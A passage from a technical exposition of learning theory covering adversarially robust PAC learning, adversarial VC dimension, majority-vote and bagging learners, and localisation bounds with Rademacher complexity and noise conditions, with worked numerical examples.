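Conversely, a finite adversarial VC dimension implies that d′ is finite, because an input lies in the margin set exactly when h is robustly wrong under both labels. So for a class with finite d, the adversarial VC dimension is finite exactly when the margin sets have finite VC dimension. Some perturbation sets make d′ infinite even when d = 1, and uniform convergence then fails.

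### Finite perturbation sets

Suppose U(x) never contains more than k inputs. A spam filter might face k known ways of rewording each message. The robust losses of h on n examples depend only on its labels for the nk possible inputs, and by Sauer's lemma the class produces at most (enk/d)^d labellings of them. To shatter n examples it needs 2ⁿ patterns, so

n/d ≤ log₂(ek·n/d),

which limits n to order d log k. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, credit this bound to a 2022 paper by Attias and colleagues. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) obtains the slightly weaker d log(dk) by using (nk)^d in Sauer's lemma.

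For d = 10 and k = 100, a sample of 116 examples gives 11,600 inputs and at most 2^116.2 patterns, which is enough for shattering. A sample of 117 examples gives at most 2^116.4 patterns, fewer than the 2^117 that shattering requires, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most 116. Using Sauer's original sum lowers this bound to 112. Raising k from 100 to 10,000 increases the first bound only from 116 to 189.

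*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gives an earlier version of the bound, with k log k in place of log k. Its proof allows a different hypothesis for each of the k perturbations and multiplies k separate counts, which gives about 16,500 in the same example. Attias and colleagues also state the bound for mixtures of hypotheses. Their argument for mixtures replaces the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima, which is at least as large. But the inequality reverses for examples with random sign −1, so the printed proof covers only single hypotheses.

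The adversarial dimension can grow like log k, since the grid class has d = 1, k = 3^D and adversarial dimension at least D. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use a different learner to remove the log k factor from the number of examples needed.

Although the argument counts nk inputs, a learner should not treat them as nk separate training examples. Ahmadi and colleagues give a case with thresholds on a line, 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and 100 perturbations of each. Of the positive examples, 99 have a single perturbation at 0, and one negative example has all 100 of its perturbations there. The other perturbations are easy to classify. On the enlarged sample, labelling 0 negative causes 99 errors and labelling it positive causes 100, so ordinary training labels it negative. An attacker can then fool the classifier on 99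 of the 200 examples, compared with only one if 0 were labelled positive.

### From finite sets to a continuous ball

A continuous ball contains infinitely many inputs, so the d log k bound is infinite. The dimension can still be finite, as it is for halfspaces.

The set of allowed perturbations is finite for digital images. If pixels take whole-number values and the attacker may change each by up to 8 levels, then k = 17^784 for 784 pixels, and log₂ k is about 3,200. For halfspaces, the upper bound based on k is about 2.5 million. The actual adversarial VC dimension is still 785 if we ignore the limits at black and white, because the best attack on a linear score always uses the largest allowed changes.

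A grid can replace a continuous ball only if the classifier is controlled between grid points. Mustafa and colleagues' covering bound uses a Lipschitz condition for this. Labels alone are not enough, because a hypothesis that labels a single real number +1 can have that number between any two grid points. Suppose the classifier's score changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and every point of U(x) is within τ of a grid point. If the margin exceeds λτ at every grid point, the prediction is correct on all of U(x). The counting argument then applies to a larger loss, which counts an example as an error if any grid margin is at most λτ. Halving the grid spacing multiplies k by about 2^D, so log₂ k increases by about D.

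The structure of some attacks permits a much smaller finite set. A patch attack covers part of an image with an arbitrary pattern, so it can produce an enormous number of images. Ahmadi and colleagues use PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues that blanks out blocks of the image. If the underlying classifier is correct under every pair of masks, the defended prediction is correct for every patch. The robust loss over pairs of masks is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss over patches. With 36 mask positions, k is at most 36² = 1,296, and log₂ k is only about 10.

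### Neural networks

Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, study networks in which every unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum, so each unit is a halfspace. They claim that a network with E weights has adversarial VC dimension of order E log E, which matches the known bound without an attacker. The attacker changes only the inputs to the first layer, and an attacker does not change the VC dimension of halfspaces. Qi and Wilder therefore multiply the pattern counts of the individual units, as in the ordinary proof.

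This proof has a gap, because the corrupted outputs of separate units do not determine which combinations of outputs an attacker can reach. Two networks show this at the input x = 0 with ε = 0.1. Each outputs +1 only when both of its hidden units are active. In the first network, one unit is active for x > 0.02 and the other for x < −0.02, so the attacker can switch either one on or off but can never activate both. In the second, the units are active for x > −0.02 and x < 0.02, so both are active at x = 0. Each unit outputs ⊥ in both networks and the output layers are identical, yet only the first network resists the attack when the label is −1. The claimed bound may still be true, but the product of the counts does not prove it.

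A bound on the adversarial VC dimension only guarantees a robust risk close to the lowest in the class. It does not imply Qi and Wilder's further suggestion that such networks could be highly resilient to attack given enough training data.

They leave ReLU networks open, because VC dimension is not defined for a unit with real-valued output. For finite perturbation sets, the d log k argument requires only an ordinary VC bound for the whole network. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a bound of order W²L²(log W + log L) for width W and depth L. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, attacked by up to 8 levels per pixel, multiplying this bound by log₂ k gives about 58 billion, ignoring constant factors.

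Quantifier elimination, a method from logic, shows that the dimension is finite for continuous balls. Gourdeau uses it to prove a bound of order D³ for halfspaces with the exact-in-the-ball loss and an ℓ₂ attack. The statement "some perturbation of length at most ε makes the two halfspaces disagree" is a formula built from polynomial inequalities. A theorem by Renegar removes the quantifier "some perturbation" and gives a much longer formula in the weights and the original input, with up to 10^(CD²) inequalities for some constant C. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension of a class defined by such a formula is at most of order the number of parameters times the logarithm of the formula's size and degree. Here there are about 2D parameters and the logarithm is of order D², so the bound is of order D³. *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks* applies the same kind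 of theorem to ordinary networks with polynomial activation functions.

The two theorems also cover ReLU networks with the usual robust loss. Polynomial equations and inequalities can describe each unit's output, so the formula can treat these outputs as unknowns alongside the perturbation. With P weights and H hidden units, the bound on the adversarial VC dimension is of order P²(D + H), up to a logarithm, so the dimension is finite under ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks of any radius. For the network with 100 hidden units, P is 78,601 and the bound is about five trillion, ignoring constants.

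## What can be learned robustly when uniform convergence fails?

When the adversarial VC dimension is infinite, a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM) can fail however large the sample is. Other learners can still succeed if the ordinary VC dimension d is finite, but they may have to be improper.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) build such a class in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They take 3n inputs, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of n of these inputs, the class contains one hypothesis that outputs −1 at a single perturbation of each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses output −1 at the same point. Every hypothesis therefore classifies all 3n clean inputs correctly, but an attack succeeds on each of its n chosen inputs.

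The VC dimension is at most 1. To shatter two points, the class would need one hypothesis that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 only at the first. Two hypotheses would then output −1 at the same point, which the construction rules out.

Suppose the data are uniform over an unknown set of 2n of the 3n inputs. The hypothesis whose weak inputs are the other n has zero robust risk. A proper learner that sees n examples can avoid weaknesses on those examples, but it must still return a hypothesis with n weak inputs. If the set is chosen uniformly at random, each unseen input belongs to it with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least n/2 of the weak inputs lie in the set, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

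With n = 1, for example, there are three inputs and three hypotheses, each weak on a different input. A learner that has seen the first input must choose a hypothesis that is weak on the second or the third. Half the time, that input occurs in the data, and the robust risk is then 1/2.

This class makes proper learners fail only at sample size n. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine one such class for each n, and make every hypothesis output −1 on the clean inputs of all the other classes, so that it is useless on those inputs. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, and no proper learner can guarantee a small robust risk on it, however large the sample.

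The same example shows why the empirical robust risk does not converge uniformly. After n examples, at least n of the 2n inputs remain unseen. The hypothesis that is weak on n unseen inputs has an empirical robust risk of 0 and a robust risk of 1/2. The combined class contains such a hypothesis for every n, so the largest gap between the two risks never shrinks. All these hypotheses have zero ordinary risk, both on the sample and on the distribution. The grid class of Cullina and colleagues also contains minimisers with a large gap, but a learner can avoid them there by marking a distant point, whereas every useful hypothesis here has n weak inputs.

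An improper learner can output a majority vote of hypotheses, which is not in the class. At any perturbation of the 3n inputs, at most one of their hypotheses outputs −1, so a majority vote of any three outputs +1 everywhere and has zero robust risk.

The construction needs perturbation sets whose size grows exponentially with n. For sets of at most k inputs, it shows only that a proper learner sometimes needs on the order of log k examples.

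### Boosting and sample compression

Montasser and colleagues also give an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set. In the realisable setting, it trains an RERM on every subset of O(d) training examples. It then looks for a combination of the resulting predictors that is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

Because there are only finitely many candidates, the learner can reduce a possibly infinite set of perturbations to a finite one by keeping a single perturbation from each group that no candidate can tell apart. It then combines the candidates by boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on the points that earlier choices got wrong and picks a candidate with low weighted error. Such a candidate always exists. By classical VC theory, the weighted points include a set of about d points such that every hypothesis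 correct on that set has weighted error below 1/3. An RERM trained on the original examples of those points is correct on all perturbations of those examples, so its weighted error is below 1/3. After enough rounds, for each perturbation, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are correct.

The learner can then discard most of the candidates. The number it must keep depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the size of the largest set of hypotheses whose labels form every possible pattern as the input varies. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, d* = 2, because two lines can divide the plane into four regions but three lines produce at most seven of the eight patterns. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit. Randomly selecting on the order of d* candidates changes every vote share by less than 1/18, so the majority stays correct.

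The final vote depends on only k training examples, where k is of order d·d*. Such a predictor is a sample compression scheme, and a short argument bounds its risk without uniform convergence over the class. Fix which k examples determine the predictor. The other n − k examples are then fresh data, and a predictor with robust risk above η is correct on all of them with probability at most (1 − η)^(n−k). There are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples in order, so with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk is at most

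(k log n + log(1/δ))/(n − k).

Achieving robust risk η therefore takes on the order of d·d*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the agnostic setting, the learner first finds the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis classifies robustly, then boosts on that part. This procedure takes on the order of d·d*/η² examples.

For d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047. With k = d·d* = 20,470 and a million examples, the first term of the bound is still 0.29. The learner also makes on the order of n^d calls to an RERM, so it shows what is possible in principle but is not practical.

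### A dimension for robust learnability

Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. For example, halfspaces over infinitely many features have infinite VC dimension. But if an attacker can overwrite all but ten of those features, a learner can ignore the corrupted ones and needs only on the order of ten examples for a fixed target accuracy.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for robust learnability. The condition is based on a graph whose vertices are all the data sets of n labelled examples that some hypothesis classifies robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they differ in one example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and receives z must choose between the two labels, so choosing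 a direction for every edge defines a learner. The learner's leave-one-out mistakes are its robust errors on each example after training on all the others. For any data set, the number of these mistakes is at most the number of examples with an edge pointing away from that data set.

The best choice of directions gives a nearly optimal learner for every class and perturbation set. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n. The associated dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, under every choice of directions, a data set with at least n/3 such examples. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. In the realisable setting, the number of examples needed is proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

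The graph contains every robustly learnable data set of size n, so no one could run the learner on a large problem. The dimension is also hard to evaluate directly. Montasser and colleagues bounded it by about d·d* and conjectured that it is at most a constant times d for every perturbation set. If so, the factor d* in the 2019 bound would be an artefact of the method.

### Learning with tolerance

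Tolerant learning avoids the factor d* by relaxing the target. The attacker can move an input by up to r, but the learner only has to match the best hypothesis under attacks of radius (1 + γ)r for some γ > 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit the idea to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, and report that later "almost proper" learners need a sample size roughly linear in d. A fully proper learner can still fail under this relaxation, even when d = 1.

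When γ is positive, there is a gap between the two radii, so the learner can replace the ball with a finite grid, but the resulting bound depends on the input dimension D. The best earlier bound was of order d(log d + D log(1 + 1/γ))/η, plus a term for the confidence level. For d = 10, D = 784 and γ = 0.1, the expression in the outer parentheses is about 1,880.

### Majority votes over bootstrap samples

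Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, a preprint from August 2026, proves the 2022 conjecture with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, which trains a predictor on each of many random samples from the training data and takes a majority vote. Each run of the learner picks a number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and trains an RERM on them. In the realisable setting, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has robust risk at most

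C(d + log(1/δ))/n

for a universal constant C. The number of examples no longer depends on d*. The bound also removes the factor log k for finite perturbation sets and the bracket in the tolerant bound, since it allows γ = 0.

The vote succeeds where a single RERM fails because different RERMs may be wrong at different perturbations, as in the class above. An attacker can fool a single RERM with any perturbation that it gets wrong, but fooling the vote requires one perturbation that at least half of the RERMs get wrong.

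For each input x, let φ(x) be the perturbation misclassified by the largest share of RERMs trained on random samples of size n. Because φ does not depend on any one sample, replacing every x by φ(x) gives an ordinary learning problem. The hypotheses h(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d, and every RERM is correct at φ(x) for each of its own training examples. By a recent result on ordinary classification, the average squared share of RERMs that are wrong at φ(x) is at most of order d/n. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of inputs x for which at least half of the RERMs are wrong at φ(x) is therefore also at most of order d/n.

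The learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies this argument to the uniform distribution over the training examples. A bootstrap sample omits any given example with probability at least 1/e, and an RERM can be wrong only on an example that its sample omitted. The error rate on an omitted example is therefore at most e times the overall rate. This bounds the leave-one-out mistakes, and averaging over different values of t gives a bound that holds with high probability.

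In the agnostic setting, Montasser combines the new learner with the 2019 reduction. This gives an excess robust risk of order at most √((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n).

### How many training runs are necessary?

The computation still depends on the dual dimension d*. The vote uses on the order of d* + log(1/δ) RERMs, because that many are enough to approximate the vote share at every point of the input space at once. For halfspaces, d* is of the same order as d, but for classes at the upper limit with d = 10, it is 2,047.

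Montasser proves that some classes require this many calls to an RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the returned hypotheses. Without an attacker, three calls to an ordinary empirical risk minimiser are enough for an optimal learner.

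The case d = 1 and d* = 3 shows the idea. Suppose two calls have returned the hypotheses f₁ and f₂. The construction contains two points on which each returned hypothesis gives the same label twice, while all the others tell them apart:

| Hypothesis | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Any other | +1 | −1 |

The correct hypothesis is very probably among the others, because the class is large and many candidates remain after seeing the sample. The construction also randomly relabels the inputs, so the learner cannot tell which point is which and can do little better than guess. More data does not help, because most test inputs come from parts of the input space that the sample does not cover.

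This lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the RERM. A learner that uses other information about the class, such as the geometry of halfspaces, may need fewer calls.

### At most 60d leave-one-out mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same realisable rate in a September 2026 preprint. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2, trains an RERM on those it kept, and repeats. The exact version takes a majority vote over all 2ⁿ subsets of the sample. The proof that this vote makes few leave-one-out mistakes uses only Sauer's lemma and counting.

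Suppose some hypothesis robustly classifies n given examples. For each example i, we form the vote from the other n − 1 examples and check whether an attacker can fool it on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which an attack succeeds, and let zᵢ be one successful perturbation for each such example i. We want to show that q is at most 60d.

If the vote without example i is wrong at zᵢ, then at least half of the RERMs trained on subsets that omit i are wrong there. Half of all 2ⁿ subsets omit i, so at least a quarter of all subsets give an RERM that is wrong at zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, an RERM is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q fixed perturbations. If fewer than 1/16 of the subsets led to q/5 errors or more, this average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4, because no RERM can make more than q errors. So at least 1/16 of the subsets lead to at least q/5 errors.

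By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most M ≤ (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q fixed points when q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16M) different subsets. However, an RERM trained on example i is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. Every subset that leads to this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

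2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. More generally, it fails for every d whenever q ≥ 60d.

The attacker's choices enter the proof only through the fixed points zᵢ, so the ordinary VC dimension is enough. The proof does not require counting patterns of robust losses, of which there can be 2ⁿ for the class at the start of this section.

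A new example is exchangeable with the training examples, so the expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.06. Solving the inequality for d = 10 instead of using the general constant lowers the bound on the number of mistakes from 600 to about 350, and the bound on the risk to 0.035. The constants matter more for neural networks, because if d equalled the 78,601 weights of the small network in the previous section, 60d/n would fall below 1 only with more than 4.7 million examples.

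The leave-one-out bound also settles the 2022 conjecture with an explicit constant. If we direct each edge of the graph according to the vote's prediction, at most 60d examples in any data set have an outgoing edge, so the dimension is at most 180d.

To obtain a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train votes on the first t examples for a range of values of t, then take a majority of these votes. They also replace the 2ⁿ subsets with a random selection of order d* + log(n/δ) subsets for each t.

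The proof requires exact RERMs. If adversarial training misses a perturbation of a training image, the network may be wrong at zᵢ even though its training subset included example i. The second count then no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether bagging improves adversarially trained networks, but neither preprint reports such an experiment.

The vote is improper, but for some classes a learner can replace it with a single hypothesis from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this is possible when the projection number is finite. This number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of hypotheses, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Their proper robust learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/η examples. The class that no proper learner can robustly learn must therefore have an infinite projection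 number.

### The agnostic rate

In the agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis makes robust errors, so Hanneke and Shaeiri no longer fix the vote threshold at one half. They average the vote shares over a range of t up to about two thirds of the sample, then use the last third to choose the threshold with the lowest empirical robust risk.

The analysis uses Rademacher complexity, but only for ordinary errors at fixed points. For example i, let pᵢ be the largest share of RERMs, trained without that example, that are wrong together at one of its perturbations. Fix a perturbation zᵢ that attains this share. Now draw a random subset and let σᵢ be +1 if the subset omits example i and −1 if it contains it. These are independent fair signs. With eᵢ = 1 if the RERM trained on the subset is wrong at zᵢ and 0 otherwise,

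Σpᵢ = 2E[errors on examples in the subset] + 2E[Σσᵢeᵢ].

Let r be the smallest number of robust mistakes any hypothesis makes on the whole sample. The first term on the right is at most r, because the RERM minimises robust mistakes on its subset, which contains on average half of the best hypothesis's mistakes. The second term is at most 2n times the Rademacher complexity of ordinary errors at the points zᵢ, a bound of order √(dn). These points no longer depend on the hypothesis, so the difficulty with Rad(L̃) does not arise.

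This already gives the slow rate √(d/n) for the average leave-one-out loss. To improve on it, the proof ignores the first α of each pᵢ, which reduces the term √(dn) to order d/α. Choosing α at the end gives the first-order bound. If R* is the best robust risk in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess robust risk is at most

C[√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n].

The learner does not need to know R*, d or α. Unlike the fast rates of Mustafa and colleagues, this bound applies to the robust 0-1 loss and does not assume a smooth loss.

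With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and without the constant and the log(1/δ) terms, √(R*d/n) + d/n is 0.001 for R* = 0, 0.004 for R* = 0.01 and 0.017 for R* = 0.25. Montasser's agnostic bound, evaluated the same way, is 0.29 for every R*.

### In what sense is robustness free?

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". Their rates match the known lower bounds for ordinary classification, which is the special case where the attacker can change nothing. No learner can therefore improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets at once.

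This is consistent with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning for two Gaussian distributions. The 2026 theorems compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest for robust learning, whereas these Gaussians are unusually easy to tell apart without an attacker. Montasser and colleagues state that learning them robustly takes at least on the order of √D/log D examples.

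For D = 784, √D/log D is about 4, while halfspaces have d = 785. The distribution-free theorems allow on the order of 785/η examples with or without an attacker, so an attack could make an easy problem much harder without contradicting them. The first-order bound also allows for this. If an attack raises the best achievable risk from 0 to 0.25, the expression in the example above rises from 0.001 to 0.017.

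The rates are also not sharp for every perturbation set. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, one example is enough in the realisable setting, whatever d is, because its label determines which constant classifier is robust.

In their 2022 paper, Montasser and colleagues prove a stronger limit on what they call local learners, which are given the perturbation sets of their training examples but not those of other inputs. They construct many pairs of inputs with opposite labels. A third point between the two inputs of each pair is a perturbation of exactly one of them, and the class allows every labelling of these middle points. A learner given all the perturbation sets can label every middle point correctly without any data. A local learner has to guess the middle point's label for each pair missing from its training sample, and for any sample size there are perturbation sets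 that give it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6.

An RERM uses only the perturbation sets of its training examples, so adversarial training and both bagging methods are local. The class in this construction has infinite VC dimension, so the construction does not contradict the 2026 theorems. Randomised smoothing, a practical method that classifies a test image by a vote over many noisy copies of it, is not local. No simple formula is yet known for the number of examples that a class needs under a given perturbation set. Another conjecture from the 2022 paper proposes a simpler dimension based on the same graph, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as an open problem.

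## What is localisation, and why can it give faster rates?

The first-order bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri falls like 1/n only when the best risk in the class is close to zero. Localisation can give a rate faster than 1/√n even when the best classifier makes many errors, provided that every classifier with nearly the same risk as the best one also makes nearly the same predictions. Statisticians developed the technique for ordinary learning, so this section explains it without an attacker.

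Let f* be the predictor with the lowest risk in F, and let f̂ be an empirical risk minimiser. The excess loss g_f is the loss of f on an example minus the loss of f* on it. Write Pg for the mean of a function g over the distribution and Pₙg for its average over the n training examples, so that Pg_f is the excess risk of f. Since f̂ has the lowest training loss, Pₙg_f̂ is at most zero, and therefore

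Pg_f̂ ≤ (P − Pₙ)g_f̂.

A global bound replaces the right-hand side with its supremum over F. Suppose F contains one classifier that is always right and one that is wrong on half of all inputs. With n = 10,000, the second classifier's training error typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.005. The learner would choose this classifier only if its training error fell to zero, 100 standard deviations below the mean, but the global bound still includes its deviation of 0.005. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, give this as the reason global complexities cannot yield rates faster than 1/√n.

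### Talagrand's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality, which gave the confidence term in the standard theorem, uses only the range of the losses. Talagrand's inequality also uses their variance. In one version by Bartlett and colleagues, if every function in a class G has variance at most r and takes values in an interval of length 1, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−x)

sup over g in G of (P − Pₙ)g ≤ 4 E Rad(G) + √(2rx/n) + 4x/(3n).

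For 95% confidence, x is about 3. With n = 10,000 and r = 1/4 (the largest variance such functions can have), the middle term is 0.012, the same as McDiarmid's inequality gives. With r = 0.001, the term is 0.0008. Talagrand's inequality is therefore no tighter than McDiarmid's on the whole class, but it can be much tighter on a subset whose members all have small variance.

### The Bernstein condition

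The excess loss of f* itself is zero on every example, so its variance is zero too. The Bernstein condition extends this to predictors that are nearly as good as f*. It requires constants B and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that every f in F satisfies

Var(g_f) ≤ B(Pg_f)^β.

For the 0-1 loss, g_f is non-zero only where f and f* disagree, so its variance is at most the probability of disagreement. The condition holds if every classifier with nearly the lowest risk agrees with f* on nearly all inputs, and fails if some classifier has almost the same risk as f* but errs on different inputs. When β = 0 the condition is trivial, because bounded losses always have bounded variance.

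We can now use a bound on the excess risk of f̂ to shrink the class. Applying Talagrand's inequality to all of F shows that the excess risk of f̂ is at most some δ₁. So f̂ belongs to the class of predictors with excess risk at most δ₁, where the Bernstein condition limits the variance to Bδ₁^β. Applying the inequality again to this class gives a smaller bound δ₂, and so on. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, calls this iterative localisation.

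Suppose each step turns a bound r into √(dr/n), with d = 10 and n = 10,000. Starting from 1, the first step gives the global rate, √(d/n) ≈ 0.032. The next three steps give 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015, and the bounds approach d/n = 0.001. Each step can fail with probability e^(−x), so keeping 95% confidence over ten steps instead of one means raising x from 3.0 to 5.3.

### The fixed point and the main theorem

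Bartlett and colleagues choose a quantity T(g) that is at least the variance of g, usually the mean of g². They define the local Rademacher complexity at radius r as the expected Rademacher complexity of the functions g in G with T(g) ≤ r.

A function ψ(r) is sub-root if it is non-negative and non-decreasing, and ψ(r)/√r never increases as r grows. Quadrupling r therefore at most doubles ψ(r). Every sub-root function except the zero function has exactly one positive fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*, because ψ(r)/r strictly decreases from above 1 to below 1 as r grows.

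The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every g in G takes values in an interval of length b.
- Every g in G satisfies Var(g) ≤ T(g) ≤ B·Pg.
- ψ is sub-root, and for r ≥ r* it is at least B times the local Rademacher complexity at radius r.

Then for any K > 1 and x > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every g in G satisfies

Pg ≤ (K/(K − 1))·Pₙg + 704K·r*/B + x(11b + 26BK)/n.

If G is the class of excess losses, the second assumption is a Bernstein condition with β = 1. The term with Pₙg is at most zero for f̂, so the excess risk of f̂ is at most of order r* + x/n.

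The constants 704 and 26 fall to 6 and 5 if T(αg) ≤ α²T(g) for α between 0 and 1 and ψ also covers the star hull of G, which contains every g in G and all its scaled-down copies αg. The proof of this version leaves a function unchanged if T(g) ≤ r and multiplies it by r/T(g) otherwise. The resulting functions have variance at most r and lie in the star hull, so Talagrand's inequality bounds their deviations in terms of ψ(r). Because ψ is sub-root, ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*) for r ≥ r*, so every deviation is at most r/(BK) once r exceeds a multiple of r* plus a term of order x/n.

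Undoing the scaling shows that a function with T(g) > r satisfies

(P − Pₙ)g ≤ T(g)/(BK) ≤ Pg/K.

If this function were the excess loss of f̂, then Pₙg ≤ 0 would force Pg ≤ 0. Since T(g) ≤ B·Pg, T(g) could then not exceed r. The excess loss of f̂ must therefore satisfy T(g) ≤ r, and its mean is at most r/(BK). The theorem covers the whole class, but the bad predictors no longer contribute to the bound for f̂.

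### Rates for a class of dimension d

Koltchinskii works out the case where the functions lie in a d-dimensional linear space. If a function g satisfies Pg² ≤ r, its vector of coordinates in an orthonormal basis has length at most √r. The random fluctuations of the d basis functions form a vector of typical length at most √(d/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the local complexity is at most ψ(r) = √(dr/n), and solving √(dr/n) = r gives r* = d/n.

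With d = 10 and n = 10,000, r* is 0.001, while the global rate is 0.032. Taking B = 1, b = 2, x = 3 and K close to 1, the full theorem with the smaller constants gives 0.014, compared with 0.088 for the global bound with its factor of 2 and confidence term. With the constant 704, the theorem's complexity term alone would be 0.70, and it would fall below the global term 2√(d/n) only after about 1.2 million examples.

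The rate is slightly worse for a class of VC dimension d, because the standard estimate of its local complexity contains a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues obtain a fixed point of order d·log(n/d)/n, which is 0.0069 here.

For β below 1, predictors with excess risk at most δ have variance up to order δ^β. The fixed-point equation becomes √(dδ^β/n) = δ, and its solution is (d/n)^(1/(2 − β)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates for d = 10 are:

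| Bernstein exponent β | Rate | Excess risk at n = 10,000 | Examples needed for excess risk 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (d/n)^(1/2) | 0.032 | 100,000 |
| 1/2 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1 | d/n | 0.001 | 1,000 |

### Massart and Tsybakov noise

In classification, the Bernstein condition usually comes from an assumption about noise in the labels. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label at every x, and no classifier has a lower risk. Both standard noise conditions assume that F contains this classifier, which is therefore f*. Disagreeing with f* at x raises the probability of an error there by |2η(x) − 1|. The excess risk of f is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs, counting zero where f and f* agree.

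Massart's condition requires that, for some γ > 0, |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every x. The excess risk is then at least 2γ times the probability of disagreement, which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 1/(2γ). If each label is flipped with probability 10%, γ is 0.4 and B is 1.25, but if the probability is 49%, γ is 0.01 and B is 50.

Tsybakov's condition allows some inputs to have labels close to a coin toss, as long as they are rare. In the form used by Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, it requires that for some α between 0 and 1 and every t > 0,

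P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^(α/(1 − α)).

This implies the Bernstein condition with β = α. To see why, suppose f and f* disagree with probability p, and choose t so that the right-hand side equals p/2. At least half of the disagreement then lies where |η(x) − 1/2| > t, so the excess risk is at least tp. Since t is proportional to p^((1 − α)/α), the excess risk is at least a constant times p^(1/α).

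For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x, so that the best threshold is 1/2. Moving the threshold to 0.6 changes 10% of the predictions and raises the risk by only 0.01. In general, a shift of s changes a share s of the predictions and raises the risk by s², so β = 1/2. If η instead jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at 1/2, the same move raises the risk by 0.08, and β = 1.

According to Hanneke and colleagues, Massart and Nédélec proved the best general bound for empirical risk minimisation under Tsybakov noise in 2006, with rate ((d/n)·log(n/d))^(1/(2 − α)). The logarithm matters at realistic sample sizes. For α = 1/2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the rate is 0.036, slightly above the global 0.032. The known lower bound has no logarithm. The August 2026 preprint closes this twenty-year-old gap, for sufficiently large n, with a learner that divides the inputs into regions of roughly equal noise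 and limits the error in each. This learner is proper, whereas in the realisable setting some classes need an improper learner to reach the optimal rate.

For squared error, the Bernstein condition holds without any noise condition if the class is convex and predictions never miss the target by more than 1. Bartlett and colleagues note that the mean of (f − f*)² is then at most the excess risk. The loss has slope at most 2 on this range, so β = 1 and B = 4.

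A fast rate for a surrogate loss does not always give a fast rate for classification error. Ohn and Kim explain in their localisation tutorial, *Toward fast rates*, that for strictly convex surrogates the general guarantee bounds the excess 0-1 risk only by the square root of the excess surrogate risk. A 1/n rate for the surrogate therefore guarantees only a 1/√n rate for the excess 0-1 risk. The hinge loss avoids the square root, but it needs Tsybakov's condition to satisfy the Bernstein condition.

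### When localisation gains nothing

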